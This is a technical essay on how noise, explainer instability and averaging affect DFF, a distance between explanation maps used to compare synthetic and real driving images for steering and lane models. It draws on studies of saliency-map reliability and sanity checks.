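Suppose the true correlation between decisive-feature distance and output agreement is −0.6, so that pairs with more similar outputs tend to have more similar evidence. Suppose also that the reliability is 0.9 for output agreement, which is easy to measure, and 0.25 for DFF. The observed correlation would then be −0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.25), or about −0.28, so a fairly strong relationship would look weak.

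| Reliability of DFF | Observed correlation, if the true one is −0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.54 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.18 |

Random scatter around the noise floor distorts the correlation, as do differences in the floor between pairs. A floor that is the same for every pair has no effect, because adding a constant to all the distances leaves the correlation unchanged.

The formula is for Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The DFF papers instead report Spearman's rank correlations, which noise usually weakens too, but not by exactly this factor. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent of the true values and of each other, which is doubtful for DFF. On an image where the steering model is not locally robust, small rendering differences may change the steering angle and also make the map less stable. Low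 output agreement would then go with a high noise floor, and the two measures could correlate even if the evidence never changed.

Attenuation can be severe in real data. *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues* (2015) examines how well a gene's messenger RNA level predicts its protein level in different tissues. The measured correlation was 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance. Correcting for noise raised the estimate to roughly 50% of the variance, although according to the paper this figure is uncertain because the reliabilities were low.

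Corrected correlations are often very imprecise. In one of Moss's examples, the observed correlation is 0.57, the reliabilities are 0.56 and 0.55, and the corrected value is 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. In another, the observed correlation is 0.20, the reliabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, and each of the three estimates comes from 100 observations. The 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.16 to 0.996. Moss's method is deliberately cautious, but the example shows that a weak observed correlation between two noisy measures can be consistent with a wide range of true correlations.

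A weak correlation between DFF and output agreement therefore cannot show on its own that DFF carries new information. A tester could estimate DFF's reliability by computing it twice on the same pairs with independent seeds and correlating the two lists of distances. The high correlations between restarted maps do not measure this reliability, because they describe how stable a single map is, while DFF depends on the difference between two maps. If the two maps are alike, most of their stable content cancels, and noise makes up a larger share of what is left.

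The counterfactual and gradient distances have a correlation of 0.128 for steering, but each could still be reliable because they measure different things. If they estimated the same quantity with independent errors and equal reliability, the correlation would be a rough estimate of that reliability, which would be very low.

If DFF turned out to be reliable but uncorrelated with output agreement, it would be measuring something that output agreement misses. That could be the texture of the images rather than the model's evidence. The distance between two edge maps, for example, might also be reliable and uncorrelated with output agreement.

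### Ranking simulators and training generators

Averaging over many pairs makes a simulator's mean distance more precise, but it doesn't remove the noise floor. The floor doesn't affect rankings if it is the same for every simulator, but it may differ because the explainer can be more stable on one kind of image than on another.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 0.010 | 0.015 |
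| Variance of real maps | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Variance of synthetic maps | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Expected measured distance | 0.035 | 0.030 |

Simulator A could preserve the model's evidence better than simulator B, yet B could get the lower score because its images give steadier maps. B might, for instance, render smoother surfaces, so that the search runs into fewer kinks. Testing on a million pairs would increase confidence in the wrong ranking without correcting it.

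Diedrichsen and colleagues show that even a small imbalance in noise can bias a comparison based on distances. They simulated recordings of pure noise for four conditions and tested which of two hypotheses about the similarities between conditions fitted better. The noise in neighbouring conditions had a correlation of 0.15, which slightly lowered the distances between them. Neither hypothesis was true, yet the same one fitted the ordinary distances better in 76.8% of the simulations. With corrected distances, each hypothesis fitted better in half of the simulations.

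Scatter between pairs also makes it harder to compare simulators that are close. In the November benchmark, the baseline generator's steering DFF had a standard deviation about as large as its mean. A generator whose images had visibly failed got the lowest lane-line C-DFF of the ten. Safaei and colleagues cite that case when they warn against ranking individual generators on steering or lane lines. Choosing the lowest of ten scores also favours generators that scored low by chance, so the winner's distance will tend to rise when someone measures it again.

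Training a generator to minimise DFF builds the same errors into the generator. For an unbiased explainer, the expected loss is D(θ) + V(θ), where θ is the generator's settings, D is the true distance and V is the noise floor. If V is constant, it only makes training slower and less steady. If V depends on θ, the generator can lower its loss by producing images that get more stable maps, without bringing the model's evidence closer to its evidence on the real image. With an edge-tracing explainer, the loss would mostly reward copying edges.

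In the original paper, Safaei and colleagues train a calibrator, a small network that adjusts the generator's settings, on the sum of an image loss, an output loss and DFF. They acknowledge that the explainer's randomness adds noise to this feedback. They choose the generator's random seed with an evolutionary search, which tries 32 candidates at a time and moves towards those with lower losses. If all 32 had the same true distance, the lowest measured value would lie about two standard deviations below the average by chance.

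In November, they retrained the generators' weights instead, using an explainer that needed less compute than the one in the evaluation. It took fewer steps and aimed for a larger change in the output, one that flipped the output's sign. Training therefore minimised a somewhat different distance from the one used to evaluate the generators. This mismatch and the noise could each have contributed to the lack of a significant improvement, though the paper proposes other causes and the experiment cannot separate them.

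### The reliability of metrics built on maps

Most research on this kind of reliability is about metrics that score how faithful a map is, not distances between maps. These metrics also turn a map into a number, and they have much the same problem.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters agree and whether tests of the same trait give similar results. They used a small image classifier, 10,000 test images, four explainers and an edge detector whose output doesn't depend on the classifier. One family of metrics deletes pixels in order of their scores and tracks the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly if the most relevant pixels are deleted first and slowly if the least relevant are. Another metric, which they call faithfulness, deletes single pixels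 and correlates each pixel's score with the resulting change in confidence.

The metrics ranked the explainers inconsistently from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings, the best result was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Without the edge detector, it was 0.37. The average scores over all 10,000 images were very precise, but they poorly predicted which explainer would do best on the next image.

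The metrics also gave conflicting results. For the four explainers, the correlation between the faithfulness metric and deletion of the most relevant pixels ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the ranking of the explainers reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing such areas with the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. They tested only one model and present the results as proof that such metrics can fail, not that they always do.

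A reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that nobody can check directly whether a metric measures an explanation's quality, because the correct explanation is unknown. Instead, they test whether the metric barely changes when they add slight noise to the image or the model's weights, and whether it changes clearly when the noise is strong enough to alter the prediction. They combine the results into a score from 0 to 1, and on ImageNet photographs the ten metrics they tested scored between 0.48 and 0.70.

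Some of the metrics were stable but unresponsive. The Pointing Game checks whether a map's highest score falls on the labelled object. In one of the tests, slight noise left 93.5% of its rankings of explainers unchanged, but strong noise lowered its scores in only 2.6% of cases. The metric records only hits and misses, so many of the scores probably stayed the same. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) objects more generally to metrics with one fixed correct answer per image. Several models can make the same prediction from different pixels, yet an explainer like the edge tracer would score well on such a metric by giving them all the same map.

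Newer studies find similar disagreement in other settings. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explainers for models that read documents, found that one faithfulness metric correlated with others at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two did not correlate with the rest. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) applied reliability checks to eight metrics for maps that explain a model's uncertainty. Most metrics ranked the explainers consistently from sample to sample, a better result than Tomsett and colleagues found. But a sample that scored well with one explainer often did not score well with another.

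The closest parallel to DFF comes from medical imaging. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, compares heatmaps for a model that looks for lesions in synthetic mammograms. The researchers changed the X-ray dose or rotated the image, then measured the difference between the heatmaps in several ways, including mean squared error, the distance DFF uses. The distances fluctuated noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable. But a rotation of 50 degrees, the largest illustrated, is not negligible, and the distances alone could not show whether the model or the explainer caused the fluctuations.

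## Testing an explainer before comparing its maps

The distance between two maps does not show whether their difference comes from the model or the explainer. To find out, the tester has to change one thing at a time and see how the maps change. The six tests below start with the explainer's own search and end with the distance formula. The search is tested first because, if it never finished, any later test can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

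| Test | What the tester changes | Result to hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Nothing | Each search moved the output by the intended amount |
| Repeatability | Seed or starting point | Repeated maps of one image are much closer than real and synthetic maps |
| Input sensitivity | The image, too slightly to affect the output | The map barely moves |
| Dependence on the model | The model's weights | The map changes a great deal |
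| Planted evidence | What a copy of the model relies on | The map moves to the planted evidence |
| Settings of the distance | Grid size and scaling | The conclusion stays the same |

### Convergence

A counterfactual map is meaningful only if the search succeeded, which for DFF means moving the output by about 0.1. In October 2026, Safaei and colleagues reported checking 50 searches per model, all on synthetic images.

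| Model | Valid runs | Median distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 100% | 0.404 |
| Drivable area | 100% | 0.00145 |
| Lane lines | 100% | 0.00883 |

A run counted as valid if it finished without a numerical error and produced a map with finite values, which is a very weak requirement. The drivable-area and lane-line searches did well against the paper's tolerance of 0.08, but the median steering search missed by five times that tolerance.

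The size of the miss is also strange. If the target lay 0.1 from the starting output, as it does in the November paper, a search that did nothing would miss by only 0.1. A miss of 0.404 would mean that the output went about 0.4 past the target or moved 0.3 in the wrong direction. The October target may instead have been on the far side of zero, since the paper calls the 0.1 a "target-side margin". In that case, many searches may have stopped short. Smaller steps would help with an overshoot and more steps with a shortfall, but the median absolute miss doesn't show which occurred.

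The November acceptance rule helps by requiring the output to move by at least 0.08. But it accepts movement in either direction and sets no upper limit, so an image whose output jumped by 0.5 would qualify. This affects the distance because, in a roughly linear model, the strength of the map grows in proportion to the movement. If the output moves by 0.1 on the real image and by 0.2 on the synthetic one, the second map will be about twice as strong even if the evidence is the same.

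For every search, a tester should record how far the output moved, in which direction, and whether the search had to fall back on its best failed attempt. The explainer fails the test if fallbacks are frequent or if the movement differs clearly between real and synthetic images. Doubling the number of steps on a few images is a useful extra check, because the map should hardly change if the search had already finished.

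Other explainers need different checks. A plain gradient involves no search, so there is no convergence to check. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. If they don't, the numerical integral used too few steps.

When the search converges, it has found a change that moves the output. There may be many such changes, and another run may find a different one.

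### Repeatability

Safaei and colleagues did a restart check on DFF in the November paper. They ran five searches on each of six real frames, adding a little random noise to the starting image each time, and compared the pooled maps.

| Model | Mean cosine similarity | Mean rank correlation | Score size at which restarts alone would match the baseline DFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
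| Drivable area | 0.960 | 0.918 | 0.043 |
| Lane lines | 0.968 | 0.928 | 0.014 |

The similarities look reassuring, and the paper calls restart variation a "limited" source of error, but the tester needs that variation in the same units as DFF to see which is larger. DFF is a mean squared difference between scores, so a cosine similarity of 0.905 can't be compared directly with a DFF of 2.38 × 10⁻⁴.

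To estimate the noise floor, the tester uses DFF's own distance measure to compare every two runs on the same image. Five runs give ten distances per image. The floor for a real–synthetic pair is the average of the two images' mean distances. If the ten distances average 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ on the real image and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ on the synthetic image, the floor is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If single runs on the two images are typically 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart, that leaves 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for everything else, including any real change in evidence.

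The last column of the table is a rough substitute calculated from the published similarities. It gives the typical (root-mean-square) score at which restarts alone would produce a distance equal to the baseline generator's mean DFF. Scores of that size are quite possible, since the optimiser's first step alone moves pixels by about 0.02 or 0.03. In the November concept analysis, the steering score for poles also shifted by an average of 0.0205 with one generator, which can only happen if pole cells often score at least that much. The true floor could be higher, because cosine similarity ignores differences in overall strength between restarts. The published check is therefore compatible with a floor that makes up anywhere from a small part of DFF to most of it.

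All six frames were photographs, so the floor for synthetic images, the other side of the comparison, is unknown. Six frames is also a small sample, even though five restarts give ten comparisons per frame.

An explainer fails this test if most real–synthetic distances fall within the range of the restart distances. For decisions about single pairs, the 95th percentile of the restart distances is a safer threshold than their mean, because about half of the distances caused by noise alone would exceed the mean.

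Passing a consistency test is not evidence that an explainer is faithful. Lago and colleagues list consistency as the first thing to check in a medical heatmap, but they also show heatmaps whose strongest region is well away from the lesion. They knew where each lesion was because the mammograms were synthetic. They conclude that a consistent method can still do poorly at locating lesions.

### Input sensitivity

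Restarts leave the image alone. A sensitivity test changes the image by an amount that should not matter and measures how far the map moves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate:

L̂(x) = max ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within ε of x

This is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image. Computing it requires a search for the worst x′, which they limited to 200 maps per input, or 40 for the slower explainers LIME and SHAP. In one example, a classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, yet the gradient maps were very different. They also define a weaker version that takes x′ only from other examples in the test set. For driving video, neighbouring frames could serve as those examples.

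Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that no value of L̂ is good or bad in itself, so its main use is to compare explainers. L̂ can also grow without limit. In the lane-line model max(x₁, x₂), the gradient map flips between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), which gives a ratio of 100. It also flips between (1.0000, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1.0000), where the ratio is 10,000.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a related measure without the division, called max-sensitivity:

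SENS(x) = max ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖, over all x′ within r of x

In the lane-line example it is 1.41 for both pairs of inputs. Max-sensitivity is at most r times the Lipschitz estimate for the same radius r, and it is easier to estimate by random sampling.

The tester can also convert max-sensitivity on pooled maps into DFF's units by squaring it and dividing by 256. A max-sensitivity of 0.25 equals a DFF of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, about the baseline generator's average for steering. If invisible noise can change the pooled steering map that much, a real–synthetic distance of ordinary size could arise without any visible difference between the images.

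Random sampling can badly underestimate the maximum, though. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, replaced it with a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection:

1. It starts with 1,000 slightly altered copies of the image.
2. It scores each copy by how much the map changed, and gives a negative score to any copy whose predicted class changed.
3. It picks copies with a probability that rises with their score, swaps random halves of their pixels in pairs, and alters a few pixels at random.
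4. It repeats the scoring and mixing for 500 rounds.

The search needs only the model's outputs and the finished maps, so it works for counterfactual explainers too. The table compares the search with random sampling, using 500,000 altered images for each method. Each value is the largest mean squared distance between maps, averaged over 100 images.

| Images | Random sampling | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
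| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.271 | 1.549 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.589 | 42.436 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.013 | 3.204 |

On the faces, a tester who relied on random sampling would have underestimated the worst case by a factor of almost 250.

Huang and colleagues also ran the search in the opposite direction, looking for images that change the predicted class but leave the map nearly unchanged. On ordinary networks, the worst-case maps had average correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 with the originals. This error is more dangerous for a tester because the distance between the maps is small even though the model's behaviour has changed.

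For simulation testing, how often a random change disturbs the map may matter more than the worst case. Huang and colleagues estimate the probability that a random nearby image keeps its class but has a map whose correlation with the original map is below 0.4. Because this can be extremely rare, they break it into a chain of milder events, each with a probability of about 0.1 given the one before, and multiply the probabilities. The estimates range from about 45% for the small photographs to around 2 in 100 trillion for the faces. An explainer with a bad worst case can therefore still produce maps that random noise almost never disturbs.

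The full search is impractical for DFF because, at one second per map, 500,000 maps would take nearly six days for a single image. A search with 50 copies and 20 rounds would take about 17 minutes and should still improve on random sampling. The tester would also replace the fixed class with a limit on the change in steering angle, in line with the output condition that Kiourti and colleagues recommend. If the explainer is random, the tester must fix the seed during the search, or the search will collect seeds that happen to score well instead of sensitive images. Zhao also co-wrote the original DFF paper, which cites *SAFARI*, but the DFF papers don't include such a search on their own explainer.

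Whether high sensitivity counts as a failure depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explainer should be more stable than the model it explains. They argue that someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including unstable ones, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon wants only the stable ones. Simulation testing is closer to debugging, so a tester who switches to a more stable explainer may hide a real weakness in the steering network.

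Low sensitivity is no guarantee of quality either. As Yeh and colleagues note, the best possible score goes to a map that never changes at all. They therefore pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity:

INFD = E[(I·M(x) − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random, sizeable change to the image, and the formula compares the change in output that the map predicts with the actual change. This comparison suits maps whose scores act as weights, such as gradients, but not DFF's counterfactual maps, whose scores are the sizes of edits.

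### Dependence on the model

An explainer that only traces edges could pass every test described so far. To detect this, the tester has to change the model while keeping the image the same.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two ways to test an explainer. In weight randomisation, the tester replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the new map with the original. The cascading version randomises the layers cumulatively from the output back towards the input, while another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. In label randomisation, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains the same architecture until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of the properly trained model. A map that stays the same after either change can't be explaining what the model learned.

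Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in these tests. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative signals passing back through each ReLU, barely changed even when every layer was random.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the measure. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, so the outline of the object survives and only the signs become scrambled. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 review, also notes that some metrics separated trained from randomised networks even though the maps looked very similar. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascading test on a newer type of network and finds more similarity with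 Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. A tester should therefore choose the measure in advance, and DFF's own distance is the obvious one to include.

Safaei and colleagues ran the cascading test, which the original DFF paper had only mentioned as a safeguard, on all three driving models. For steering, the rank correlation with the intact model's map fell from 1.00 to a minimum of 0.44 partway through, then rose to 0.56 by the time all the weights were random. They conclude that the map depends substantially on the trained weights, and they attribute the remaining similarity to the geometry of the image, which gradient-based explanations are known to pick up.

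That reading seems fair. Leftover training can't explain the 0.56, since the correlation was lower when some trained layers were still in place. The choice of measure may explain part of it. DFF's maps record the absolute change at each pixel, which makes this a sign-free test, and Integrated Gradients maps also stayed similar in the sign-free version. Recording whether the search brightened or darkened each pixel would allow a signed test.

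The correlation of 0.56 also needs a baseline, because maps of two unrelated frames may correlate just because the road is always at the bottom of the image. If the trained model's maps of unrelated frames also correlate at about 0.56, the randomised network may have preserved little beyond this layout. If they correlate at about zero, the randomised network reproduced much of what was specific to the frame, which would be stronger evidence against DFF.

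For drivable area and lane lines, the maps from the randomised models became almost constant, which leaves the rank correlation undefined. The explainer passed in the sense that its maps changed, but the flat maps may only mean that the randomised models hardly responded to the image and the search failed. Checking whether the search converged on those models would settle this.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task as well as the explainer. An image of a handwritten digit on a black background contains nothing else, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and both maps may correctly highlight it. To remove this overlap, they designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso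 and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's map highlighted the relevant photograph, while the random network's map covered both. This held for Guided Backpropagation as well as the plain gradient.

Their revised test averages the difference between trained and random maps over several tasks, including artificial ones. Both explainers pass it, so Yona and Greenfeld raise a second objection, that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate good explainers from bad ones. They still accept that a map should depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the original tests to detectors, which are closer to driving models, but the same objections seem to hold.

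Road scenes have the overlap they describe, because lane edges are among the strongest edges in the image and are also what a good steering model should use. Some of the 0.56 may therefore reflect correct evidence. A task with a known answer can test whether it does, which randomisation can't.

### A planted change of evidence

In the planted-patch experiment, Safaei and colleagues built such a task for steering. The patch sat in the top left corner and covered 4.9% of the frame. After fine-tuning the two copies of the model, they checked that each had learned the intended rule. The patch-reliant copy's output correlated at 0.99 with the angle encoded in the patch, and it varied little (standard deviation 0.011) when the road changed behind a fixed patch. The road-reliant copy's output correlated at 0.92 with the original model's. They then computed maps for all three models on the same 60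 frames.

| | Original model | Road-reliant copy | Patch-reliant copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map weight on the patch, relative to chance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Output agreement with the original | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Distance from the original's map | – | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

The value of 3.5 has a 95% interval of 3.2 to 3.8. On every frame, the patch-reliant copy's map put more than twice as much weight on the patch as the road-reliant copy's did. It was also 2.1 times as far from the original map. An explainer that traced edges would have given all three models the same map and failed the test.

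The maps are less precise than the value of 3.5 suggests. The patch covers 4.9% of the frame, so 3.5 times chance is only about 17% of the map's total weight. The other 83% fell on parts of the image that this copy had learned to almost ignore. Some of that weight may reflect real sensitivity, because ordinary changes in the road can barely affect a network that still responds to faint artificial patterns there. Some may come from an optimiser that moves every pixel a little. A tester who didn't know about the patch could easily misjudge from such a map how much the model relied on it.

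The outputs also matched less closely than the phrase "right output, wrong reason" implies. An agreement score of 0.66 corresponds to a gap of nearly 5 degrees in steering angle and is slightly below the original DFF paper's pass mark of 0.7. The comparison between the copies is still fair because both had the same score, but an ordinary output check might have flagged many of these frames.

The patch's location also made the test easier. The road rarely reaches the top left corner, which partly explains why the road-reliant copy scored below chance there. Safaei and colleagues leave patches that overlap the road to future work. Such patches would be a harder test, and a more realistic one if the concern is a model that switches from lane paint to cracks in the asphalt.

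Other constructions were less successful. Similar copies of the drivable-area and lane-line models did not work, and neither did gradient-designed shortcuts in synthetic images. Safaei and colleagues also added a local cue of increasing strength to synthetic images, and DFF between the clean and altered images rose steadily for all three models. As they point out, any alteration to an image changes DFF, so the rise does not show that the models relied on the cue. The experiment needed a placebo, an equally visible alteration that the models ignore.

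A test closer to an ordinary DFF comparison would change the image instead of the model. The tester would first train one copy of the steering model to follow the patch when it is present and the road when it is not. The tester could then freeze that copy and compare the same frame with and without the patch. The model would use different evidence in the two frames but output roughly the same angle. A patch in another corner, with no link to the angle, could serve as the placebo.

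Even if the explainer detects a bright patch that controls the entire output, it might still miss a partial shift from lane lines to kerbs. The result also applies to a fine-tuned copy, not to the network that the tester wants to evaluate.

### Settings of the distance

The last test keeps the maps fixed and varies how the tester compares them. When Safaei and colleagues varied the pooling grid, the correlation between DFF and output agreement changed by at most 0.04 for any model. Rank agreement between grids was at least 0.86, which means that at most 3 of the 45 pairs of generators swapped order.

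A conclusion fails this test if it holds on one grid but not on another. Stability across grids is weaker support than it looks, though, because every grid pools the same full-resolution maps. If those maps contain errors that extend over large areas, the errors will appear in every grid and make the rankings agree.

Scaling is the other setting to check, since DFF mixes the location of evidence with the strength of the map. The published rank correlations can't divide a single pair's distance between the two, but an exact split is possible. For pooled maps R and S,

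DFF = [(‖R‖ − ‖S‖)² + 2‖R‖‖S‖(1 − cos)] / 256

where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of squared scores and cos is the cosine similarity of the two maps. The first term depends only on their strength. The second is zero if they have the same pattern, whatever their strength.

The four-cell example of sky and road illustrates the split, using 4 in place of 256. The real map was (0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.03).

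| Synthetic map | DFF | Part due to strength | Part due to pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence moved to the sky: (0.04, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every score doubled: (0.02, 0.02, 0.10, 0.06) | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

A tester who ranked pairs by DFF would send the doubled map for review first, and a reviewer looking for misplaced evidence would find none.

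In the November data, the weak relationship between DFF and output agreement did not depend on this mix. Replacing DFF with a distance that ignores strength changed the correlations by no more than 0.05. The split is more useful for individual pairs. If the strength term dominates, the tester should check the convergence records before attributing the difference to the simulator, because a search that overshot on one of the two images would produce the same result.

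## Averaging over seeds, noise and explainers

If repeated maps of the same image differ, testers usually average them. They can average over random seeds, noisy copies of the image or different explainers. Averaging over seeds reduces the effect of randomness in the search, while averaging over noisy copies changes which function the map describes. Averaging over explainers reduces error only if they all estimate the same quantity. In all three cases, an error that every map shares remains in the average.

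### Averaging over seeds

Suppose each run gives a cell's score an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two runs on the same image have correlation ρ. The average of K runs has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Averaging K = 10 independent runs, each with variance σ² = 0.01, reduces the variance to 0.001 but does not reduce bias. If the runs' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.0055, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.005. The errors are correlated because they have common causes, such as too few search steps or a kink in the model close to this image.

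Single runs with this variance have a noise floor of 0.02, so pairs with true distances of 0.01 and 0.04 measure 0.03 and 0.06 on average, as before. Averaging ten independent runs per image lowers those measurements to 0.012 and 0.042, nearly restoring the fourfold ratio. If the runs are correlated with ρ = 0.5, averaging ten of them only lowers the measurements to 0.021 and 0.051.

Averaging can also make the floor look lower than it is, because repeated maps of one image differ only in the errors that change between runs. With ρ = 0.5, single runs are 0.01 apart on average, half the true floor. Averages of ten runs are 0.001 apart, while the true floor is 0.011.

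The tester has to average the maps before computing the distance. Averaging ten distances computed from single runs would give a steadier number, but its expected value would still include the full floor of 0.02.

DFF's maps record the absolute change at each pixel, so averaging over runs can't remove all the noise. Suppose a pixel has no effect on the output, and the search raises it by 0.02 in half the runs and lowers it by 0.02 in the other half. The signed changes average to zero, but the absolute changes average to 0.02, which leaves a background in the map. If the background is equally strong on both images, it cancels in the distance between their maps. If it is 0.01 stronger on the synthetic image, it adds 10⁻⁴ to DFF no matter how many runs the tester averages. Averaging the signed changes before taking absolute values would remove this background, but it could also cancel real evidence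 if some runs brighten a lane line and others darken it.

Sometimes the runs differ because the search has several correct answers. For example, when the search looks for a change that raises the lane-line function max(x₁, x₂) by 0.1 at (1, 1), some runs return (0.1, 0) and others (0, 0.1). Their average, (0.05, 0.05), is not a correct answer because it raises the output by only 0.05. But it does show that the search chose each line about equally often, which may be more useful to a tester than either map alone.

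The mean is also sensitive to failed searches. If a cell scores 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 across five runs, the mean is 0.098 and the median is 0.02. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, describe both as ways of finding a central map, with the mean minimising the total squared distance to the individual maps and the median minimising the total absolute distance. The median is safer when a few runs fail, although excluding searches that did not converge addresses the cause more directly.

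The DFF papers differ in how much they average over seeds. The original paper by Safaei and colleagues uses 80 seeds by default. If the runs are independent, averaging over that many removes nearly all the run-to-run noise. In 2026, Safaei and colleagues ran only one search per image, from a fixed starting point, so there is no seed to average over. A tester would first have to add random starting points, as the restart check did.

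### Averaging over noisy copies of the image

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over copies of the image with random noise added:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇F(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed the method in *SmoothGrad* (2017) because a network's derivatives can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved along a short line from an image to a copy that looked identical and tracked the derivative for a single pixel. The derivative changed substantially, even though the network classified every image on the line correctly.

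With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a different function. Define the smoothed model as the average output over noisy copies, F_σ(x) = E[F(x + ε)]. For ordinary networks, including ReLU networks, differentiation and averaging can trade places:

∇F_σ(x) = ∇E[F(x + ε)] = E[∇F(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. The equality requires signed gradients. For F(x) = |x| at x = 0, the noisy gradients are +1 and −1 equally often, so they average to zero, which is correct because the smoothed function is flat there. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 1. The equality also requires the gradient to be linear in the model. A counterfactual search is not linear in this way, so averaging DFF's maps over noisy images would not give the counterfactual map of a smoothed model.

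Smoothing the lane-line function with noise of 0.1 on each input brings its maps at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) much closer together. The left line's score becomes the probability that it is the stronger one after the noise is added, which is Φ((x₁ − x₂)/(0.1√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The maps become about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.003. The function changes only slightly, with an output of 1.05 instead of 1.00.

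Smoothing also shrinks differences that matter. At (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), one line is clearly stronger than the other, and a tester might well want to know that the model has switched between them, but smoothing still reduces the distance from 1 to about 0.27. The table gives the distance for other gaps between the two lines and other noise levels.

| Gap between the lines | No noise | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
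|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The noise level therefore sets how large a difference the comparison ignores. A tester should choose it in advance, based on which differences are too small to matter. Choosing the level that gives the smallest distances would always favour more noise.

In a camera image, noise on individual pixels may do less than the example suggests. Suppose the network measures a line's strength by averaging 400 pixels. Independent noise of 0.1 per pixel then shifts that average by only about 0.005. For a gap of 0.01, the distance between the maps falls from 1 to 0.71, not to 0.003. Pixel noise smooths the model's response to fine patterns but has little effect on kinks that depend on larger features. A tester worried about harmless differences in brightness or texture could add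 such variation instead.

SmoothGrad's random samples also create a noise floor. In the example with a gap of 0.01, each noisy copy gives a map of (1, 0) or (0, 1). With 50 samples per image, sampling alone adds about 0.010 to a true smoothed distance of 0.003. Using the same 50 noise patterns on both images cuts this added error to about 0.001, because most patterns then select the same line in both.

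Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little visible change beyond 50 samples. They chose these values by eye. With no correct map for comparison, they also judged the method by eye, on 200 random images. They could not tell whether the noise in the original maps reflected how the network works. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings and describes it as still uncertain whether the removed noise encodes real features of the model.

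In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) measured how much small random changes to 500 photographs altered explanation maps on average. SmoothGrad's maps changed 16% to 46% less than plain gradient maps, depending on the network.

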